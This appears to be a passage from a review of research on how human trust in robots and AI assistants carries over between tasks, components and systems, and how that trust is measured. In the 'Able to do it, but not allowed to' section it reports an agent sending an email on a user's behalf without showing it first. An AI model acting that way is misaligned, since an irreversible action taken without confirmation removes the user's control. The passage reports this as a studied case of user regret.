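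The sorting exercise may have exaggerated the effect of similarity. Participants had just divided the tasks into groups, which may have encouraged them to use the same groups when they rated their trust.

### Placing tasks on a map

Soh and colleagues also built a mathematical model to predict these ratings. It gives every task a position in a space, and places tasks close together if people tend to trust the robot similarly on them. When the robot succeeds or fails at one task, predicted trust changes most for the tasks closest to it.

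The positions come from the words that describe each task. Software trained on a large amount of text represents every word as a list of 50 numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. Soh and colleagues average the lists for all the words in a description such as "pick and place a glass cup". The model learns from many participants' trust ratings how to reduce this average to three numbers, which are the task's coordinates. The space is called latent because nobody measures the coordinates directly.

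The similarity between two tasks is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. It is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. In the simplest case, where the person has seen only one task, a success that raises trust in that task by one unit raises trust in every other task by one unit times the similarity. The model finally converts these units into a trust score between 0 and 1. With invented distances, a success at picking up a bottle would have these effects on someone who started at 0.5 for everything:

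| Task | Distance | Similarity | Trust after the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the same bottle | 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Pick up a can | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Pick up a lemon | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Go to the door | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Similarity has the same role here as the correlation between spreadsheets and contracts had for Helen, but the model uses the tasks' positions to estimate a separate correlation for each pair.

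Distance is the same in both directions, so this version can't explain why success at a hard task raises trust on an easy one more than the reverse. Soh and colleagues solve this by giving the model one imaginary past success and one imaginary past failure, and letting it learn where to place them on the map. The robot starts with less trust on tasks near the imaginary failure and has to do more to earn trust there.

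They tested several versions on tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One level of trust for all tasks, updated after each result | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Map of tasks, updated by Bayes' rule | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| The same map, with a learned correction to Bayes' rule | 0.156 | 0.163 |

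The best model's predictions were off by about one point on the original seven-point scale. A model with a single level of trust did only slightly worse, so the map helps but isn't essential for a rough prediction. The correction also improved the results, which suggests that people don't update their trust exactly according to Bayes' rule.

The model's only information about tasks comes from their descriptions in words, so it can make unreasonable predictions. After the robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model sensibly predicted trust of 0.86 in the robot's ability to go to the table and 0.61 in its ability to pick up a banana. But it also predicted trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to "navigate to the moon".

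### From a spaceship to a warehouse

*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) found that trust transferred much less when the robot's surroundings changed as well as its task. In the first study, 26 people spent three minutes in a virtual spaceship, where a robot repaired damaged tubes at their command. They then moved to a virtual warehouse with the same robot and decided how far to trust it with ten new jobs. Another 25 people went straight to the warehouse.

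Average trust in the robot was almost the same in both groups, with medians of 3.4 and 3.3 out of 5. But the medians for trust in it to fix broken equipment were 3.5 and 2. Law and colleagues suggest the difference arose because people who had been on the spaceship knew that the robot had a welder, which was hidden inside its body in the warehouse.

Perhaps the others assumed that robots work, so they learned nothing new from seeing a good one on the spaceship. To check this, Law and colleagues put 29 more people on the spaceship with a faulty robot. It misheard a destination, wrongly denied that a tube was damaged, got its welder stuck and forgot that it had finished a repair. These people also trusted it about as much in the warehouse, with a median of 3.35. But all the errors happened during the training session and the robot soon recovered from each, so they may have looked like early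 problems that would pass.

In the third study, 52 people watched online videos of the robot doing four warehouse jobs. After each video, they rated their trust in the robot to do a different job. They later rated how similar the jobs were. Overall, similarity had no significant effect on trust. Trust rose with similarity for 12 people, fell with it for 23, and showed no correlation for 17. Law and colleagues conclude that trust transfer depends on the individual.

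That conclusion may be right, but these counts are weak evidence for it because each person rated only four pairs of jobs. If two sets of normally distributed ratings are unrelated, a correlation calculated from four pairs is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so about half of the people would show a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 by chance alone.

The study also measured how much people trusted the robot with the second job, but not how much the video had changed their trust. People may think, regardless of the video, that any robot can stack boxes but few can welcome visitors. Soh and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people before and after.

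The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Repairing a tube is similar to fixing broken equipment, and trust did carry over between those tasks. The other warehouse jobs may have been too different from anything the robot did on the spaceship. Law and colleagues had expected people to connect patrolling a warehouse for open boxes with looking for broken tubes, but not everyone would necessarily see the resemblance.

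They also suggest that surroundings may matter more for robots than for people. Someone who finds a robot in a warehouse may assume that its owner bought it for warehouse work and that it can therefore do any job there, whereas a person might be there for many reasons.

### What a machine can do and what it aims at

Most of these experiments concern competence, but users also judge what a machine is trying to achieve. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues studied both kinds of judgment, using 400 online participants and a simulated drone. The drone was either good or bad at flying in poor weather, and either cautious or willing to take risks for a larger reward. In each round, participants could let the drone choose where to go or give up some points to take control.

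People first watched the drone search for targets. Then it had to make maps, which required the same flying skill but a choice between accuracy and coverage instead of one about risk. It also had to fight fires, which required a different skill but a similar attitude to risk. If people had a single overall opinion of the drone, the two new tasks should have affected all their ratings in the same way.

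Among the 200 participants who believed they were working with a robot, judgements of the drone's skill and of its attitude to risk carried over separately from one task to another. On a 100-point scale, ratings of its skill changed by an average of 14 points between searching and mapping, and 17 between searching and fire-fighting. Ratings of its willingness to take risks changed by 22 and 16 points respectively. Both differences are small but statistically significant and in the expected direction.

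A model that included people's separate opinions of the drone's skill and its tendency to take risks also predicted their decisions better than overall trust did. When people thought the drone tended to take risks, those who liked risk handed over control more often and cautious people did so less often. A user could therefore be very confident in a drone's skill and still reasonably take control when the task calls for a different balance between risk and reward than the drone's.

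Attitude to risk is different from benevolence or integrity, since a cautious drone isn't kinder or more honest than a bold one. The experiment shows that people can separate a machine's skill from its preferences, but it doesn't show whether they would carry an opinion of its honesty from one task to another.

Another online experiment made honesty more important, though its 684 participants didn't know they were playing with computer programs. They played five rounds of an investment game with each of three partners. One always returned slightly more than the participant had invested, one never returned anything, and the third returned slightly more twice, then kept everything. Participants then chose one of the three as a teammate for a version of the board game Battleship.

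A large majority of participants chose the partner that had always paid them back, even when they could see how often each partner had won at Battleship. In one version, the win rates were about 12 percentage points apart. When the generous partner had the worst record, 44 of 56 participants still chose it.

Honesty mattered in Battleship too, so this isn't necessarily trust spreading to a game where it had no place. A player could see a teammate's ships and sink them to keep the whole $50 prize instead of half. (The prize was in game money, with each dollar worth a cent.) Suppose a generous partner wins 67% of games and never betrays anyone, while a selfish one wins 91%. With the generous partner, a participant can expect 0.67 × $25, or $16.75. With the selfish one, the expected payoff is lower than that if the chance of betrayal is above 26%. After watching someone keep all the money for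 three or five rounds, a participant could easily expect a higher chance of betrayal than that.

The choice would be harder to defend in a game where the partners couldn't betray each other. A few participants had other motives. One chose a partner who had treated him badly and immediately attacked that partner's ships in revenge.

### Why people sometimes keep the parts separate

Time and workload may explain some of the disagreement between the experiments on components. According to Lopez and colleagues, most participants in this field spend less than an hour with an unfamiliar system. Only three of the studies they reviewed, including Lee and Moray's, ran over several days, and these are among the few that found component-specific trust. Many of the others also gave people a second task or little time to decide. Someone who is busy following a target may not have the attention to remember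 how well each of eight gauges has performed, and may rely on a single impression of them all because it takes less effort.

The pilots did not know their drones well either. Each saw only 24 drone performances, four in each scenario. If expertise helped them, it probably came from years of flying aircraft in which one instrument can fail while the others keep working, or from practice at doing several things at once.

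Feedback helps people distinguish the parts but doesn't always stop distrust from spreading. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw that gave participants feedback on every component's performance. Participants no longer trusted all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the others.

Making the parts look different has worked even less well. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, giving four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes did not prevent system-wide trust. The drones in the pilots' simulator differed in name and supposed capability, again without a clear effect. Perhaps users still assume that the drones come from the same manufacturer, and they would be right to expect such drones to share some faults.

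The results also depend on whether researchers measure what people say or what they do. Separate voices changed how much the students said they trusted each room, but had no clear effect on how often they used it. Similarly, when Xie and colleagues told half of their participants that another person was controlling the drone, those participants reported more trust than those who believed it was a robot, but did not hand over control significantly more often. A questionnaire alone would have made both changes seem more important than they were.

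Averages can hide differences between people. Hyesun Chung and X. Jessie Yang examined how people judge one automated teammate when another is present. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) reports that some participants' opinion of one agent shifted towards their opinion of the other, some participants' opinion shifted away from it, and some participants showed no bias. Shifting towards was more common than shifting away.

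If half of a system's users lower their trust in a good component by 20 points because of a bad one, a fifth raise it by 20, and the rest don't change, the average falls by only 6 points. A designer who saw only that average might decide the problem was too small to fix, even though half the users now trusted a working component much less.

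## How users extend trust in AI assistants from one task to another

An AI assistant may answer questions about photographs well but correct grammar badly. A user who switches between these tasks has to guess how much its performance will change. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 Americans to make such guesses and followed them across 7,200 trials.

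### Sentences, trips and pictures

Each participant worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks: deciding whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about images. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that 30% were right on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. Equal numbers of participants did the tasks in each possible order.

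Before each task, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get its next answer right. Then, in each of ten trials, they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and gave a new estimate.

For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their starting estimate on the next was about 3 points higher on average (a slope of 0.296). A simpler statistical model gave a difference of 4.3 points.

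Within a task, people learned slowly. To work out how fast each participant should learn, Biswas and colleagues asked beforehand how they would estimate the assistant's accuracy after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Suppose Nadia starts the grammar task at 70 and says she would go up to 73 or down to 63. Her replies imply that her starting estimate has the weight of nine earlier results, so by Bayes' rule, ten trials with only three correct answers should bring her down to 49. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. At that rate Nadia would finish at about 60, even though the assistant was right only 30% of the time. A friend who started 10 points higher would still be 7 points higher at the end, so ten trials do little to correct the expectation a user brings to a task.

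Part of the shortfall may come from the method, because careless replies to the two hypothetical questions would also lower the measured rate. An average of one half could also mean that people often keep their estimate unchanged and otherwise update fully. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses the same data to separate this inertia from learning.

The estimates affected whether people let the assistant answer. A 10-point higher estimate raised the odds of doing so by about 21%, while 10 more points of confidence in one's own ability lowered them by about 14%. At these rates, a carry-over of 3 points would raise the chance of handing over a question from 50% to a little over 51%.

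### Whether users should start afresh

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would carry no trust over from one task to an unrelated one, because an assistant's accuracy can differ so much between them. They therefore treat any slope above zero as a departure from Bayesian reasoning.

But under Bayes' rule, users should start afresh only if they think that performance on one task is no guide to performance on the other. By the transfer formula, a user who expects a correlation of 0.3 between two tasks, with equal spread in both, should raise the estimate for the next task by 3 points for every 10 points gained on the last. That is almost exactly the slope in the experiment. A correlation of 0.3 is also reasonable to expect, since scores on different AI benchmarks correlate more strongly than that across models of widely differing ability. Users who didn't know what kind of model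 was behind the simulated assistant may therefore have carried over too little trust.

In this experiment, carrying trust or distrust over from one task to another was a mistake. Every participant saw accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90% in some order, so an assistant that had just been right 90% of the time would average only 45% on the other two tasks, and one that had been right 30% of the time would average 75%. Participants couldn't have known this, and there is no reason to expect real assistants to follow this pattern, which came from the experiment's design.

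To show that users carry over too much trust from one task to another, researchers would have to find out how closely users expect an assistant's skills at the two tasks to be related. Before the first task, they could ask participants how well they would expect the assistant to do on the travel task if it got nine in ten sentences right. Or they could let participants try dozens of assistants whose skills at the two tasks were unrelated and see whether they stopped carrying trust over.

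### Optimists and pessimists

It is also unclear how much of the slope reflects trust transfer, because users differ in how much they trust AI in general. Suppose Maya expects any AI to be right 80% of the time, and Leo expects 50%. Both see the assistant get three of ten sentences right and, learning as slowly as Nadia, finish at 67% and 45%. They then forget the grammar task completely and start the next one at 80% and 50%. Maya finished higher and starts higher, so the pair adds to the slope even though neither carried any trust over from the first task.

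Differences like this were large in the experiment. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of propensity to trust automation started each task about 8 points higher. Biswas and colleagues checked whether knowledge of AI and enjoyment of thinking explained the carry-over, but not whether propensity to trust did.

An analysis in the appendix compares each participant only with himself or herself, which removes all lasting differences between participants. The slope then falls to 0.041, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to 0.14, so there is no clear sign of transfer. This analysis probably errs in the opposite direction, though. Someone who happens to start the second task with unusually high trust will tend to finish it high and then start the third at a more normal level. The high finish then comes before a lower start, which pushes the slope down. With only two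 changes of task per person, the distortion could be considerable.

The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the order of tasks and a participant's optimism had no influence on that accuracy. For each additional percentage point of accuracy on the last task, people's starting estimate for the next one was 0.088 points higher, which makes it about 5 points higher after the image questions than after grammar. If estimates at the end of those two tasks differed by 18 points, this would match a slope of 0.3. If they differed by 40, the slope would be only 0.13. However, the assistant was always 30% accurate on grammar and 90% accurate on images, so people may have been responding to the kind of work, perhaps because a program that understands photographs seems smarter than one that checks grammar.

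Biswas and colleagues also found that actual accuracy had no significant effect (0.018) once they controlled for the participant's last estimate. They conclude that performance affects users' expectations only through their subjective impressions. A perfectly rational user would show the same result, since an assistant's record can change her expectations only by changing her beliefs about the assistant.

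Repeating the experiment with a new assistant halfway through would help isolate trust in a particular assistant. If people started just as high with the new assistant, the slope would reflect their general optimism, or perhaps the last number they had typed. Only the difference between the two groups would measure that trust.

### One ability or several

People seem to expect an AI that does well or badly on one task to do the same on others, more than they expect this of a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and a partner's. Some had a human partner and some an "AI system", and the researchers matched the partners' accuracy on each topic. Two thirds of the workers learned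 the true scores after every set.

The workers distinguished between topics. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than a model with a single ability for all topics. But the workers treated the AI's four abilities as much more closely related than a person's, even after seeing its results on every topic. After the first round, workers with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already underestimated it.

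Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It is a fairly sound starting assumption about AI models, because benchmark scores correlate more strongly across models than mental test scores do across people. It failed here largely because the researchers ran six language models and picked one for each topic separately, so that the AI partner would match the humans topic by topic. Workers who thought they were judging a single system could have been judging several. Still, after 16 rounds they should have been able to see that this partner was uneven, but their final estimates for the four topics were still closer together than the real scores.

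### What one answer suggests about the next question

Users often have much less evidence than ten trials. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements to study what people infer from one answer. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tests on subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles.

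For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how well it would answer the other. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it, and trained a program to predict which ones would. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, the program ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. People's inferences therefore seem to depend on what the questions are about. For example, the program predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would make people doubt the model's knowledge of metabolism, while a correct answer about a television comedy would not affect what they expected of its arithmetic.

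The program also predicted that people would revise their estimate in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both the rarity of revisions and this difference are roughly consistent with the transfer formula. Suppose a user expects a model to be right 60% of the time in two subjects, with the same spread and noise as Sam's work for Helen and a correlation of 0.3. One correct answer in the first subject should raise the estimate for the second by 2 points, and one wrong answer lower it by 3. Many people would report such a small change as no change.

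A more capable model can do more harm than a weaker one, even when users make sensible inferences about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The user of the weaker model soon discovers its limits and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. The user of the stronger model sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do the easier kinds too, and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets the single-variable questions wrong and the other 200 right. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, this user would have been better off with the weaker model.

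Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models from 2024 or earlier. For users willing to rely on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, GPT-4's performance matched people's predicted expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who wanted to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, but the top score, from the much smaller Alpaca, was only 0.392. That gap is tiny, and the expectations came from the program rather than from people using the models, so the measurement is less convincing than the argument about calculus.

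### Mistakes that no person would make

The calculus example works because people who can do advanced calculus can nearly always do the simpler kind. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives another case, in which language models can correctly define a concept such as metaphor but then fail to recognise examples of it, a task that a person who understood the definition would find easy.

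In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether users expect AI to find the same problems hard that people do. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but the problems ChatGPT failed were no harder for people than the ones it solved. They then asked 911 other participants to predict ChatGPT's results. For every 10-percentage-point drop in the share of people who solved a problem, these participants lowered their estimate for ChatGPT by about 3 points. Another 222 participants, asked to predict a person's results, lowered theirs by 6.5 points. Participants therefore expected human difficulty to affect ChatGPT's results about half as much as a person's, although it was unrelated to which problems ChatGPT failed. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed a problem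 people find easy than when it failed a hard one.

Assuming that tasks have the same order of difficulty for AI as for people can lead users to use AI for everything or for nothing. If the assumption held, a machine that beats people at hard tasks should beat them at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their mathematical model, a user who reasons this way never settles on giving AI only one of two kinds of task, even where that would work best. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) mentions a similar tendency to decide that a language model simply can or can't do something.

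Dreyfuss and Raux then tried a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers questions about parenting and sometimes misunderstands them. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, neither an answer about where in the car to fit it nor one about brands of baby food helps, but the baby food answer is a much stranger mistake. About 900 parents and expectant parents saw useless answers that were either understandable or strange. The strange answers reduced their confidence in Dewey by 80% more, and 39% of the parents who saw them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so some of these parents turned down a good source of advice, but they had little reason to know this because they had seen a selection of its failures.

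A later experiment found much less of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans a tool attempting ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .161).

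The two experiments may have had different results because participants saw different amounts of evidence. In the mathematics experiment, they saw ChatGPT attempt one problem and had to rely on their own assumptions about the rest. In the diagram experiment, they saw ten diagrams in order of difficulty, followed by a summary of the errors, so anyone could see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people accept unhumanlike errors if the pattern is clear, just as they accept that a calculator can't hold a conversation.

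### Able to do it, but not allowed to

When an assistant can act as well as answer, users must also decide what it may do without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students give five jobs to OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send emails. The students rated each job from 1 to 5.

| Job | How well it went | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
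|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The assignment had the highest stakes, but students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the easy jobs, probably because they could check the file before handing it in. They couldn't take back an email once the agent had sent it, and all 20 students objected that it had done so without showing them the email first, although several thought the email was good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked.

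Pochampally and colleagues conclude that users calibrate trust for each task and not for the agent as a whole. The ratings show that users distinguish between tasks, but they don't rule out transfer, because a good result on one task could have raised trust in all the others without changing the differences between them. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that expectations of competence may carry over between tasks, while the control users want depends on the task. That seems plausible, and it would explain why their students appear to distinguish between tasks so much more than the participants who estimated accuracy for Biswas. But there is little evidence for it, because only one of the five tasks involved sending anything to another person, and the students also thought that task had gone worst.

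People's reactions to a visible mistake may depend less on the kind of work. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine themselves as patients while a technician scanned them for a blood clot, and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which 157 people dealt with an academic adviser. In some versions, the technician or adviser made an error and then corrected it, with or without help from an AI. Errors lowered all eight ratings of the technician or adviser that the two experiments shared, and the size of the drop didn't differ systematically between medicine and advising. Trust in the AI that caught the error hardly changed. However, the way the AI became involved had different effects in the two professions. In medicine, people saw the technician as more expert when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked it for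 help.

Different people judged the two professions, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether trust transfers from an adviser to a technician. The medical participants also watched a video while the others used an interactive program, which could have hidden a real difference between the professions or produced a false one.

### Blame that reaches other AI systems

Trust in one AI system can also affect trust in others, which is a separate matter from how trust carries over between one system's tasks. Biswas and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In a 2025 study by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, seeing one AI behave badly lowered people's opinion of AI systems in general more than seeing one human behave badly lowered people's opinion of other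 humans. Longoni and colleagues found the same difference when people read about failures in public services, and traced it to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

That belief is partly correct. Two companies' assistants may run on the same underlying model, and developers train their models on much of the same text. A user who catches one assistant inventing a court case therefore has good reason to check another assistant's citations, but less reason to give up a navigation app.

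### What has helped users

Biswas and colleagues recommend showing users how accurate an assistant is at each kind of task, along with a running count of its verified answers, but they didn't test this. In principle, it could correct a user's trust more than experience does. Suppose a label tells Nadia that the assistant gets 30% of grammar questions right, and she gives the label as much weight as 30 results of her own. By Bayes' rule, she should start at 39 instead of 70. If she moves only half that far, she will start at about 55, which is still nearer the truth than she would be after ten trials.

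People may not act on such figures, though. The participants who bid for the diagram tool had seen a summary of its errors. If they expected the same error rate to continue and didn't mind risk, they should have bid up to 45 cents after one error in ten and up to 25 cents after five. The actual bids were 27 and 21 cents, a difference of 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted that they could do it well. This doubt could explain why the bids were low, but only part of why they differed so little.

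Other information has had similarly modest effects. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, extra information gave participants a better idea of how accurate some of the recommendations were. But it didn't meaningfully change how far they moved towards the AI's advice. On average, they rated the AI's accuracy at 68 out of 100 with the information and 67 without. The trivia players saw scores for every topic but still underestimated how much their AI partner's performance varied between topics.

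Changing how the assistant presents itself had a larger effect. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to assign either to a person or to an AI. The person was right 78% of the time on problems that people find easy and 23% of the time on hard ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. Colours marked the two kinds, so participants could learn that it was best to give the AI only the hard ones. For half of the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and for the rest it was a nameless "black box".

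At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. Of those who used the chatbot, 34% gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of those who used the black box. The share who divided the work correctly was 55% with the chatbot and 73% with the black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the true reduction in overuse could be anywhere from about 4 to 34 percentage points. The overuse also did little harm, since giving the AI ten easy problems meant about one more wrong answer. But a plainer presentation takes little effort to try, and it worked better here than separate voices did for users of the room lights.

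Of the 20 students whose agent sent the email, 15 asked for better previews before it acts and 13 for stronger requests for confirmation. Accuracy figures or a plainer manner would not have satisfied them. Pochampally and colleagues propose letting users set permissions by type of action, so that an agent could search files freely but would always ask before sending a message. They haven't tested whether people would keep reading the previews after the first few dozen.

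## Measuring trust domain by domain

The experiments on AI assistants measured trust by asking participants to estimate how often the assistant would be right, bid money for its help, rate their trust from 1 to 5, or choose whether to hand it a question. The most widely used questionnaires don't mention a particular task, so the choice of method affects whether a study can show that trust is limited to a domain.

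### What the standard questionnaires ask

Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, surveyed workers at a small plastics factory about its top managers. The form listed the managers by name but didn't specify which tasks to judge them on. In the part on ability, workers rated statements such as "Top management is very capable of performing its job", which covers tasks as different as setting pay and buying machinery. The four statements about trust itself are broader still. One is about letting top management have "complete control over my future in this company". A worker who trusts the managers to find customers but not to set wages has to combine both judgments in one rating.

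Answers to those four statements agreed with one another only moderately. Their alpha, a measure of this agreement that normally runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.6, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Mayer and Davis attributed this mainly to the small number of statements, and found that scores were fairly stable over five months. Alpha may also have been low because different statements made workers think of different tasks.

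The most common questionnaire in research on trust in AI is a checklist written for automation. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) by asking people how closely words such as "loyalty" and "deception" were related to trust and to one another. They turned the resulting groups of words into twelve statements that respondents rate from 1 to 7, such as "The system is dependable", "I am wary of the system" and "I am familiar with the system". None of the twelve mentions a task. The original checklist didn't specify which system to rate either, because Jian and colleagues meant to measure a general feeling about automated systems rather than trust in one the respondent had used. The checklist also mixes skill with character, since "The system is reliable" was based on a group of words that included "honesty",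 "friendship" and "love".

Researchers now often replace "the system" in the questionnaire with whatever they are studying. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording, and they warn that any change may alter what the questionnaire measures. Adding a task, as in "The assistant is dependable when it checks contracts", would make the statement clearer, but it might also alter what the questionnaire measures, so researchers would have to test the new version.

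Scharowski and colleagues tested the checklist on 1,485 people who watched examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. They found that the favourable and unfavourable statements measured two separate things, although Jian and colleagues had treated distrust as the opposite of trust. D'Cruz expects distrust to spread across domains more easily than trust does. Researchers can't check this if they average all twelve answers into one score.

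The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is a newer questionnaire about trust in robots, people and other agents. In Ullman and Malle's (2019) version, respondents rate from 0 to 7 how well each of 16 descriptions fits the agent. Four of them, "capable", "skilled", "competent" and "meticulous", measure capability, and the other twelve measure reliability, ethics and sincerity. Respondents can also tick "Does Not Fit", for instance if they think it makes no sense to call a vacuum cleaner sincere.

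Malle and Ullman deliberately designed the MDMT to divide trust by quality, not by task. In their 2023 paper, *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, they say that asking "Do you trust X to do Y?" may be enough when researchers can specify Y. The MDMT is for cases where researchers can't. But people who have seen a robot load a dishwasher well and spill the soup still have to decide which tasks "competent" covers.

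Researchers could ask for separate MDMT ratings for each task to test the rule that ability, unlike character, is limited to a domain. If people follow the rule, a robot's "competent" score should differ between dishes and soup while its "sincere" score stays the same. The subscales might not be distinct enough for this test, since Malle and Ullman report that correlations between them are often above 0.5. But they also describe a study in which information about an agent's kindness changed ratings of its benevolence more than its other ratings, so people can distinguish the qualities when the evidence is clear.

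Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert, in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, sort the items of all three instruments under ability, benevolence and integrity, and argue that nobody has shown that people and robots need different questionnaires. None of the items they compare specifies what the trustee is trusted to do, except in vague phrases such as "its job".

Questionnaires written for one situation are more specific. Holthausen and colleagues (2020) wrote six statements about automated driving for people who have just experienced or watched a particular drive. Respondents judge, for example, whether the car reacted appropriately and whether they would have driven better themselves "in this situation". Researchers can ask the same questions after a drive in sunshine and another in heavy rain to see whether trust changes with the conditions. But the answers cover the car's driving as a whole, so researchers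 can't use them to separate trust in its steering from trust in its braking, or to compare trust in a car with trust in a tax program.

### A perfect average with two large errors

An invented example shows what a general question about trust can miss. A system correctly answers 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel questions and 90% of image questions. Petra and Idris each estimate its accuracy on each type of question.

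| | Actual accuracy | Petra's trust | Idris's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 30 | 55 | 10 |
| Travel | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Images | 90 | 65 | 70 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 40 |

If a researcher asked Petra only how often the system is right in general, she would say 60% and look perfectly calibrated. But her estimate is 25 points too high on grammar and 25 too low on images. From grammar to images, her trust rises by only 10 points while accuracy rises by 60. Idris would look badly calibrated on the general question because his estimates are 20 points too low on every task, but his trust rises exactly as much as accuracy does.

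Idris would also make better use of the system than Petra in some circumstances. Suppose each of them can answer half the questions in each subject correctly on their own, and hands over a subject whenever their trust in the system is above 50%. Petra hands over all three subjects and gets 60% right. Idris hands over only the images and gets 63% right. The best choice would be to keep the grammar and hand over the other two, which would give 67%.

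The general score also depends on how often each task comes up. If 80% of Petra's questions were about grammar and 10% were about each of the other two tasks, the system would be right 39% of the time, but her average trust would be 56.5%. She would now look overconfident, even though her estimate for each task hadn't changed. To judge her trust, a researcher needs her estimate for each task, the system's accuracy on each, and how often she uses it for each.

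### Ratings, probabilities, advice and money

A system that is right 60% of the time has no correct rating from 1 to 7 on the statement "The system is dependable". People may also apply different standards in different domains, so equal ratings may reflect very different expectations. Someone might give a 6 to a weather app that is right four days in five, but give a pacemaker a 6 only if it almost never fails.

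Stated probabilities avoid this problem because researchers can compare them directly with accuracy, as Biswas and colleagues did. But a probability measures expected success, which is only part of trust. A user may be 95% sure that an assistant will write a good email and still not want it to send one. The figure also depends on the difficulty of the task, so 95% doesn't show high trust if the task is adding two numbers. And people sometimes answer 50% to mean they have no idea, which can make their trust in several unfamiliar domains look the same.

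Whether people accept advice depends on how they rate their own ability as well as the adviser's. Suppose a bookkeeper thinks a program is right 90% of the time on arithmetic and 60% on law, and puts her own accuracy at 95% and 40%. She will sensibly reject its arithmetic when they disagree and accept its legal answers. Someone who recorded only her choices would conclude that she trusts it more on law, when she actually trusts it more on arithmetic. Stakes and lack of time can also make choices a misleading measure of trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which information about an expert system made users' confidence match its reliability more closely but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

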